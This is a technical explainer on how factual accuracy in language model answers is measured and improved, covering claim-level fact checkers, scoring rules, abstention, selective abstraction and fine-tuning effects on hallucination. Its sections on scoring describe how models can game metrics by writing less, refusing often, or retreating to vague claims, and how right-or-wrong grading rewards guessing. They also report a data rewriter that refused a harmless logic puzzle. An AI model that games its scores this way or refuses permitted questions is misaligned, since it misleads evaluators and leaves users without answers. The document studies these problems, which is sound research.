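The specific answer about exercise includes the sentence "In 1953 Jeremy Morris reported that London's bus conductors, who climbed stairs all day, had less of it than the drivers, who sat." A good split produces one claim about who reported the finding and when, and another that the conductors had less heart disease than the drivers. A careless split produces "the conductors had less of it", which is impossible to check without knowing what "it" is. Splitting too finely can also distort an answer's precision. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about Longwood House, a museum, which an earlier method split into four overlapping claims, starting with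 "Longwood House is a place." An answer with one true sentence and one false one should have a precision of 50 per cent, but if the true sentence yields four claims and the false one yields one, its precision rises to 80 per cent.

Some claims lose their meaning when split into smaller ones. In an example from Song and colleagues, winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. Evidence for the win and for the reputation doesn't show that the win strengthened it.

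The second step removes advice, opinions and fiction, so the score covers only part of many answers. Song and colleagues found 2.31 checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books and only 0.03 in its stories. It removes "Walk for ten minutes after lunch" because that is advice, even if following it would harm a particular reader. A platitude such as "exercise supports overall health" is either removed or kept as a claim that almost any source supports, so it never lowers precision.

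The program typically searches for evidence by using the claim as the query. In Song and colleagues' tests, the top search result supported or contradicted the claim only 36 per cent of the time. Search snippets are short, and some claims need an expert or a whole book to settle. The web may also contain support for popular misconceptions, such as the idea that exercise turns fat into muscle.

In the fourth step, search results often neither support nor contradict a claim, and the final score doesn't show this. When people judged 320 claims against search results, they found 55 per cent supported, 3 per cent contradicted and the rest inconclusive. VeriScore, the method in that paper, labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". The evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims. In a separate sample, GPT-4o claimed that Japanese people encountered tigers as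 stuffed animals before the Meiji era. This may well be true, but VeriScore marked it as unsupported. A developer looking for false claims should keep the three labels separate and have someone investigate the inconclusive ones.

The last step, the score, can reverse the ranking of two answers, as the worked example below shows.

### From FActScore to current checkers

Current practice comes from three methods published in 2023 and 2024.

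| | FActScore (2023) | SAFE (2024) | VeriScore (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it checks | Everything in the answer | Everything, after rewriting unclear references and filtering for relevance | Only checkable events and states, read with the neighbouring sentences |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search, with a fixed number of queries per claim | Google Search, with the claim as the query and up to ten results |
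| Score | Factual precision | F1, which also rewards the number of supported claims | F1, with the expected number of claims set for each type of prompt |
| Main weakness | Designed for biographies; leaves pronouns unresolved | Slow, and its filter removes some checkable claims | Long claims often come out as inconclusive |

Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because annotators were told to choose the list with the least uncheckable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce. Checking 400 GPT-4o answers with VeriScore initially cost $1,038, so Song and colleagues trained smaller open models to do the same work.

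Later studies use all of these approaches. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster checker, built on VeriScore because VeriScore suits more kinds of text. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. Some studies still use FActScore for biographies, including *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) replaces the fixed search with a language model that searches Wikipedia as often as it needs to. In a test on 500 hand-labelled statements, the model accepted 90 per cent of the supported statements, and 92 per cent of the statements it accepted were supported.

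Scores from different studies are rarely comparable, even when the prompts are the same, because the checker affects the scores. To compare two checkpoints, a developer should run the same checker on both and test that checker on a few hundred hand-labelled claims from each, since its error rates may differ between them.

### Persistent and occasional errors

A claim-level check finds false claims but doesn't show whether the model will repeat them. If the check finds that a model dated the London bus study to 1973, the next step is to ask the original question twenty more times at the settings users get, then ask it in several other wordings, and then ask directly, "In what year did Jeremy Morris publish the study of London bus crews?" Repeating the same prompt at temperature zero is useless because every error will look persistent.

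| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same wrong date in most answers, whatever the wording | A persistent error |
| A different wrong date each time | Guessing |
| The right date in most answers | An accident of sampling |
| The wrong date in long answers, the right one when asked directly | The model can recall the date but doesn't use it |

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It guessed each time, giving three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). All were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

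The error rate should count only the answers that mention the study. If six of twenty answers mention it and five of those give 1973, the rate is five in six. This matters when comparing checkpoints, because a tuned model may stop mentioning the study. The false date would then disappear from its long answers, and only the direct question would show whether the model still produces it. Small samples also leave the rate uncertain. If twenty answers mention the study and none gives 1973, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

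*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) documents the pattern in the last row of the table. The researchers wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, the model had to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. On 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 per cent across eight model setups, and many errors occurred even though the model had answered the separate questions correctly. Hu and colleagues suggest that a common association, such as Einstein with relativity, overrides the less common fact. Whatever the mechanism, teaching the model a fact it already knows is unlikely to fix this kind of error.

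A model can repeat a false claim consistently, so repetition is not evidence that a claim is true. One baseline in *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) samples several answers, groups them by meaning and accepts an answer if its group contains more than half of them. This rule filters out guesses, which tend to vary between answers, but accepts persistent errors. If a false date appears in 90 per cent of answers, two independent answers will both give it 81 per cent of the time, whereas two random guesses at a birthday will match about 0.3 per cent of the time.

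### How the scores reward evasion

Factual precision ignores how much an answer contains, so a model can raise it by writing less. To counter this, SAFE and VeriScore combine precision with a kind of recall. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $C$ the number of claims checked, and $K$ the number of supported claims expected in a full answer. Then

$$P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

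and the score is zero if no claim is supported. Here are two answers with $K=32$, the value Song and colleagues used for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 claims supported | 75% | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 8 of 8 claims supported | 100% | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The short answer scores higher on precision, and the long one scores much higher on F1. Neither metric is always the right one to use. Someone who wants an overview may accept ten unsupported claims to get thirty supported ones, but a patient asking about a dose probably wouldn't.

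The scores depend heavily on $K$. For ordinary chat prompts, Song and colleagues used 11, which would give the two answers nearly equal scores of 0.86 and 0.84. They set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers being compared, so adding a few wordy models can lower the scores of all the others. F1 can also reward padding. At $K=32$, an answer with 32 supported claims out of 64 scores 0.67, the same as one with 16 out of 16. Song and colleagues found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 43.5 out of 100, compared with 56.0 for the June version. They attribute the lower score to shorter answers, of about 9 sentences instead of 16.

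A refusal such as "I don't have reliable information about this person" contains no checkable claims, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and the program needs a rule for scoring it. Suppose model A answers all ten prompts, with 30 of 40 claims supported in each answer. Model B refuses four prompts and answers the other six, with 28 of 40 claims supported in each.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
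|---|---|---|
| Average precision, with refusals as fully supported | 75% | 82% |
| Average precision, without refusals | 75% | 70% |
| Average F1 at 32, with refusals as zero | 0.83 | 0.47 |

The first rule puts B ahead even though B is less accurate when it answers. This matters most for models tuned to stay within their knowledge, which may refuse often. The second rule can also mislead, because B may have refused the hardest prompts. It is safer to report the share of prompts answered and the number of supported claims per prompt, and to compare precision on the prompts that both models answered. The choice also matters if developers later use the score as a reward in preference tuning, because the model can learn whatever form of evasion the score allows.

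### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can score well on precision by saying too little, but most benchmarks reward it for saying too much. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make false claims after tuning partly because of how developers grade them.

The paper's argument begins with pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has seen only once or never. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that a well-calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

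Tuning could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by these scores, so they tend to favour models that guess.

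Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question, along with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60 per cent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and should abstain. At 80 per cent it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading it should answer both times.

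A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with four frontier models from 2025 and 4,326 short factual questions. It tests a simple repair in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule and the grading followed it, the repaired versions scored higher at every penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four unrepaired models scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

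The experiment shows that whether a repair looks worthwhile can depend on the scoring rule. It doesn't test whether right-or-wrong benchmarks caused the guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees that common benchmarks don't reward abstaining, but points out that changing a benchmark directly affects training only if that benchmark is also used as training data.

The main reply is that models may not follow such a rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the SFT, preference-tuned and final stages of four open models. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage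 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The models responded to the mention of abstaining and hardly at all to the threshold.

Abstention was already at 93 per cent at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. However, Moon found that abstention changed almost as little in four other models that abstained on only 38 to 66 per cent of questions. Training helped only partly. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained on two thresholds answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at the more lenient 0.3. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer 93 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

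Moon's result means that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing its chance of being right. A test should use at least two thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer questions at the stricter one. The frontier models in the 2026 experiment did abstain more at higher thresholds, so the failure may be worse in small models. Moon's result also doesn't refute the incentive argument, which is about the models developers select over many rounds of development.

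All these experiments use short questions. For long answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. The simple rule would be very strict. If each of 40 claims has an independent 98 per cent chance of being true, the whole answer has only a 45 per cent chance of being free of errors. With a threshold of 0.75, the model would have to withhold an answer in which, on average, 39 of 40 claims are correct. Deciding claim by claim makes more sense, and gives the model a third option besides stating a claim or leaving it out.

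### When a less specific claim is the right one

The third option is to give a less precise answer. "Kapiolani Medical Center", "Honolulu" and "the United States" are all correct answers to where Barack Obama was born. Cohen and colleagues score such answers by specificity, giving $1/\sqrt{j}$ points for a correct answer at level $j$, where level 1 is the most specific. Abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a model is 90 per cent sure of the hospital, 95 per cent sure of the city and 99 per cent sure of the country, the expected scores are 0.80, 0.62 and 0.56, so it should name the hospital. If it is only 50 per cent sure of the hospital and its other confidences are unchanged, the expected score for the hospital falls to 0 and it should name the city.

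A model's answers can become more specific without becoming less accurate if the model has learned more detail than its answers include. Cohen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences based on this score. On one set of questions with answers at several levels of specificity, its accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent and its informativeness score from 53 to 64. Ordinary fine-tuning on the most specific answers had already raised these to 72 and 58, so the preference training accounts for a small part of the accuracy gain and about half of the informativeness gain.

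Asking a model for a certain level of reliability doesn't seem to work. Gong and colleagues told Mistral 7B to include only information it was 90 per cent confident in. The share of biographies with at least 90 per cent of their claims supported was 5.5 per cent without the instruction and 3.8 per cent with it. Training the model on examples with the least certain claims removed raised the share to only 12.6 per cent.

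Goren and colleagues propose selective abstraction, which edits an answer after the model has written it. The model splits its answer into claims and gives a confidence figure for each. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. A program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies, and the model joins the remaining claims into a new text. The table uses invented confidence figures to show how this might work for the wrong date in the exercise answer.

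| Version of the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A 1973 study found less heart disease among London's bus conductors than among its drivers. | 55% |
| A twentieth-century study found less heart disease among London's bus conductors than among its drivers. | 88% |
| A study found less heart disease among active transport workers. | 93% |
| Research has linked activity to heart health. | 99% |

With a threshold of 85 per cent, the program keeps the second version. The study dates from 1953, so this version is true, and it still includes who was compared and what the researchers found. The last version is also true but nearly useless.

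To measure how much information a claim carries, Goren and colleagues count the things it could be true of. Let $N$ be the number of entities of the relevant type, such as people, and $n$ the number that fit the claim. The information is then

$$I=1-\frac{\log n}{\log N}$$

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while "is a person" scores zero. The counts depend on who has a Wikidata entry, and the measure would be hard to apply to advice.

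The researchers tested five models on biographies and LongFact prompts. For each method, they plotted the error rate against the share of information kept and compared the areas under the curves, where a smaller area is better. Selective abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21 per cent on biographies and 13 per cent on LongFact compared with deleting uncertain claims. The reductions were 7 and 8 per cent compared with letting the model freely rewrite each uncertain claim.

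Selective abstraction relies on the model's stated confidence. It leaves a false claim unchanged when that confidence is high, so it probably does little for many persistent errors. The error rate is also the share of remaining claims that are wrong, which slightly favours abstraction over deletion. Suppose three of ten claims are wrong and the model gives low confidence for two of them. Deleting those two leaves one error in eight claims, or 12.5 per cent. Replacing them with safe generalities leaves one in ten, or 10 per cent, though the reader may have learned almost nothing more.

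*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version with three choices: keep a claim, replace it with a less specific version, or omit it. A separate scorer estimates how well the evidence supports each version. In a calibration step, the program uses other prompts with known labels to choose the thresholds that give the best combined score while keeping unsupported claims within a limit. The combined score gives 1 point for a supported specific claim, 0.6 for a supported less specific one, 0 for an omission and −1 for an unsupported claim. The table shows the results for 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 made in answers to 2,280 LongFact prompts.

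| Treatment of the answers | Precision | Specificity kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold each whole answer | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete uncertain claims | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Three choices, fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Three choices, calibrated thresholds | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

The advantage over deletion is small. The counts suggest that both methods kept the same specific claims and that the calibrated version added 262 less specific ones, about 2 per cent of the total. The answers averaged only five claims each, while Song and colleagues expected 32 for LongFact prompts, so many claims may have combined several facts.

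Vague answers can seem reliable. Fixed thresholds have the highest precision in the table, but their combined score is barely better than that of the unedited answers. In a smaller trial by Huang and colleagues, fixed thresholds reached 99.6 per cent precision but kept only 59 per cent of the specificity, while calibrated thresholds reached 99.3 per cent and kept 94 per cent. On precision alone, fixed thresholds would look like the better choice, and a model that reduced every claim to "this is a person" would score even higher.

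A measure of retained information can detect that extreme case, but not whether the lost details mattered to the reader. Goren and colleagues therefore asked people and language models to compare the edited answers with the originals. Both generally preferred the edited ones, though the margin depended on which model had written the answers. The human votes are better evidence because reward models have been found to score vague answers higher.

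## Tracing factual errors to supervised fine-tuning

If a model wrongly dates the London bus study to 1973 in most of its answers, the error may come from SFT or from pretraining, and the fix depends on which. The easiest check is to search the SFT data for the false claim, since the model may have copied it from an example. If the search finds nothing, the next step is to test whether the base model makes the same error.

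### Asking the base model

The usual procedure is SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* The tester uses a few-shot prompt, in which a few solved questions, such as "In what year did Edward Jenner publish his work on cowpox? 1798", precede the real question of the same kind. Because the choice of examples affects the answer, Gekhman and colleagues used ten prompts, each with four random examples. For each prompt they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5, or 170 answers per question. The last column of the table gives the share of their questions, taken from the EntityQuestions dataset, in each category.

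| Category | Answers at temperature 0 | Answers at temperature 0.5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with every prompt | Any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

With fewer than ten prompts, more facts that the model does know end up in the Unknown category.

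SLiCK only records whether an answer is right, so its Unknown category covers both ignorance and false belief. In one example from Becker and colleagues, the base version of Qwen 3 4B answered ten times that dark matter makes up 27 per cent of the matter in the universe. It makes up about 85 per cent of matter, and 27 per cent is its share of matter and energy together. Such consistency suggests a false belief, so keeping the wrong answers as well as the score can help distinguish false belief from ignorance.

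The tester then asks the SFT checkpoint the same questions, both with the few-shot prompts and in its chat format. If the checkpoint gets a fact right with the few-shot prompts but wrong in the chat format, the fact has survived fine-tuning.

| Base model | SFT model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Various wrong dates | Wrong | Never known |
| 1973 nearly every time | 1973 | A false belief from pretraining |
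| 1953 | Wrong however the tester asks | Forgotten during SFT |
| 1953 | Wrong when asked directly, right with more context or after reasoning | Still stored but not used |

If testers choose many facts because the base model got them right, some of those right answers were lucky, so the model would score slightly lower on a second test even without any training. The base model's accuracy should therefore be measured from a fresh set of answers.

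### Missing facts and facts out of reach

The last two rows of the table are the hardest to tell apart, because a wrong answer to a direct question doesn't show that the model has lost the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model about 100 words of the article, ending just before the answer, and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, with two wordings in each direction. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had eight attempts at each of the four questions, and passed the recall test only if more than half of its gradable answers to each one were correct.

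GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning first, and 11 to 12 per cent with reasoning. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20 per cent of those not stored. Rare facts were the main difficulty. For the least-read fifth of the articles, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of those. For the most-read fifth, the figures were 99.5 and 84.6 per cent. Rewording a question made no significant difference, but reversing it usually did.

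The test for recall is strict, since a model that fails one reversed question is counted as not recalling the fact. The study also didn't compare models before and after tuning, so it doesn't show how much SFT contributes. But its method is easy to apply to the bus study. A tester could give both checkpoints an encyclopedia passage about Jeremy Morris that stops just before the date. If the SFT model then writes 1953, it probably still has the fact. The base model has to get the same passage, because a passage about medicine in the 1950s could also help a model guess the date.

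### What happens when SFT contains new facts

A comparison of checkpoints can show that an error appeared during SFT, but not what in the data caused it. Researchers had long suspected that training on facts the base model doesn't know leads to such errors. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S by training it on question sets of equal size that contained different shares of facts the model didn't know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it got more test questions wrong, including types of questions that were not in the training data. In a linear fit, fully learning a set of known facts raised accuracy by 7.3 points, while fully learning a set of unknown facts lowered it by 8.3. Stopping training early avoided most of the drop in accuracy.

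That experiment used one model, and its test questions included facts the model had never known. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with a cleaner design. They ran SLiCK with 20 prompts per question and kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. The facts were of four kinds, including the country a place is in and the language of a book. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and held back other HighlyKnown facts for testing. Any drop in accuracy on the test facts means the model now gets questions wrong that it used to get right.

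In the first epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the main model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent. Accuracy then fell to 78 per cent as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. Training on the known facts alone produced no such fall, and accuracy ended at 96 per cent. This is good evidence that the new facts caused the fall, rather than fine-tuning itself. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below the versions trained only on known facts.

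Accuracy fell more on less secure knowledge, with the small model dropping from about 64 to 43 per cent on held-out MaybeKnown facts. On WeaklyKnown facts, however, accuracy was higher after training on the mixture, at about 14 per cent, than after training on HighlyKnown facts alone, at 4 or 5 per cent. Removing every unfamiliar fact from the data may therefore make the model's weakest knowledge harder to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues found something similar in 2024, when training on MaybeKnown facts gave better overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones.

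### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested two repairs. Self-distillation is for developers who want the model to learn the new facts. They train the model for one epoch on known facts, freeze a copy of it as the teacher, and continue training on the full data with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_j\,\|\,p_j\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

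Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual SFT loss averaged over tokens. The teacher's probability for the $j$-th of $m$ tokens is $q_j$ and the current model's is $p_j$, both computed at temperature $\tau$. The KL term is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 and $\tau$ was 0.5.

Suppose a training example places an invented city, Bergadena, in Greece, while the teacher's probabilities for a city with that name are 60 per cent Italy, 30 per cent Spain and 10 per cent Greece. Ordinary SFT pushes Greece toward 100 per cent. With $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both at 1, the new loss is smallest halfway between the example and the teacher, at 55 per cent for Greece, 30 for Italy and 15 for Spain. Greece becomes the most likely answer, but Italy is still twice as likely as Spain.

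The formula also suggests a drawback that checking only the model's most likely answer would miss. At the paper's setting of $\tau=0.5$, Greece would get about 61 per cent of the probability in this example, so a model sampling at temperature 1 would name another country about four times in ten. A developer who uses this method should test the new facts at the temperature the model will run at for users.

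The other repair, for developers who only want to teach a way of answering, is to train only the attention layers. These layers move information between tokens, while the feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers taught the small model the question format but almost none of the new facts.

| What the researchers trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts right at the end |
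|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Everything, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Everything, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation limited the fall from the 93 per cent peak to about 2 points. Methods that restrict how far the model's parameters can move, such as weight decay and low-rank adaptation, did little better than ordinary SFT, ending between 80 and 83 per cent. Attention-only training is less dependable. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training the full attention block did not prevent the forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one of its matrices.

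In real SFT data, facts are scattered through instructions and answers. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also trained the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They tested it on 229 short factual questions that the base model reliably got right. They also gave it 200 instructions and used a language model to compare its answers with reference answers.

| Model | Preferred to the reference answer | Held-out facts right | Change from the 86.9% peak |
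|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

The pattern carries over, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Standard SFT ended only 2.6 points below the base model, or about six questions. The 86.9 per cent peak also came from standard SFT, after its third epoch, so stopping there would have preserved more facts than either repair. The paper doesn't give the preference score at that epoch. With only 200 instructions, the differences in preference between the three trained models are within the margin of error.

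### Guessing, capacity or interference

There are three main explanations for why training a model on new facts makes it worse at recalling old ones. The first is learned guessing, where the model learns to produce plausible answers from examples containing facts it doesn't know. The second is limited capacity, where new facts displace old ones because the model can store only so many. The third is interference, where learning a fact about one thing changes what the model says about similar things.

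Kaplan and colleagues distinguished between the possible causes by inventing places and assigning each to a real country. Some places had labels built from pieces of real names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the countries and the training were the same for both kinds. If guessing were the cause, both kinds should do equal harm. If capacity were the cause, the harm should depend on the number of facts, not the names.

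The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of label. With a million new facts, name-like labels reduced accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4, regardless of the number of new facts. The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like label with pieces of an identifier. Before any training, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind resembled that of real cities (1 means identical direction).

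| Label, with 10,000 new facts | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory predicts this order. Let the vector $k$ stand for a place inside the network and $u$ for a possible answer. One training step on a new place $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old place $h$ by

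$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\cdot\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. Bergadena overlaps with Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. The random identifier overlaps much less, and the same lesson hardly reaches Milan. The formula is an idealisation that predicts which facts suffer most, not by how much.

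The experiment is strong evidence against limited capacity, since the model stored a million facts about random identifiers while forgetting almost nothing it already knew. It is weaker evidence against learned guessing, because the identifiers look nothing like place names, and a model could learn to make up answers about them without changing how it answers questions about Milan. The held-out questions also cover only facts the model knew, whereas learned guessing mostly concerns what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Interference may well explain how a model loses facts, while learned guessing explains why it invents others.

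*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points to another kind of overlap. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them before SFT. New facts during SFT did more harm to a task with similar wording but a different meaning, which lost 16.6 points, than to one with the same meaning in different words, which lost 6.7. This doesn't contradict the experiment with place names, where the wording of the question never changed.

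They found two ways to reduce the harm from new facts in SFT data. The first was to include some known facts of each kind. The harm was worst when every fact of one kind was new, for example when no example about universities concerned a person the model already knew, and in that case even a few new facts did a lot of damage. The second was to train on known facts last. When known facts making up a fifth of the data came at the end, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples did not have this effect.

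That last result suggests that the model had kept many of the missing facts but lost access to them. The final dose of training can't have retaught those facts, because it covered different people from the test and helped even with kinds of fact it didn't include. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that some of the errors they measured may be failures of recall. A developer can test for this by briefly training the SFT checkpoint on unrelated facts that the base model knows. If the model then gives the 1953 date again, it had retained that fact.

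### Removing unknown claims from long answers

The experiments with 8,000 facts and with invented places use questions with one short answer. Alpaca contains longer answers, but the facts test that followed also used short questions. It is still unknown how many of the false claims in a long answer come from forgetting and how many come from a habit of filling in details. SLiCK would also need changes to sort long examples, because a single paragraph may contain both known and unknown claims.

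Becker and colleagues worked at the level of single claims. Their method, Recall Rewrite, edits the SFT data so that it asks the model only for what the base model can recall. They applied it to 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a dataset written by volunteers, as follows:

1. GPT-5 mini splits each answer into claims and sets aside those that need no knowledge, such as opinions. About 40,000 of the 64,000 claims needed some.
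2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions. The base model answers each one twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that implies it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini removes the unknown claims and smooths the text. If too little is left, it replaces the whole answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

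The process cost $44 for Qwen 3 4B and turned 302 answers into refusals. One typical edit removed only the claim about 85 per cent dark matter from an answer. The claim is true, but the base model couldn't recall it.

The sorting is far from perfect. In nine of ten answers, the base model correctly gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the Polish capital. But the questions also asked for the city, and three of them got a wrong city in response, so the claim was removed. In 19 per cent of removals, no answer contradicted the claim, but too few were judged to support it. The rewriter also refused needlessly. For example, it turned down a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today has eaten pizza, even though no claim had been removed.

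Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with three other methods. FLAME, published by Lin and others in 2024, replaces the human answers to factual prompts with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. UNIT-cut keeps the human answers but deletes claims the model assigns a low probability. (*PRISM*, published by Xu, Zheng and Song in 2026, leaves the data alone and instead changes the SFT loss to lower the model's confidence in poorly supported factual tokens.) The table shows the results when the tuned models wrote biographies of 500 people.

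| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FLAME didn't help, probably because the base model's answers contain many errors. UNIT-cut raised the share of supported claims by 9 points and barely reduced their number. Recall Rewrite raised the share by 20 points, but its model refused half the prompts and produced half as many supported claims.

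### How much of the gain comes from refusing

Recall Rewrite's FActScore of 76.4 comes mostly from refusals, because this version of the score averages over all 500 prompts and counts a refusal as fully supported. The 252 refusals contribute 50.4 points. The other 26 points come from 248 biographies, in which 52 per cent of claims were supported on average. If refusals counted as zero, Recall Rewrite would score 26.0 and ordinary SFT 33.3.

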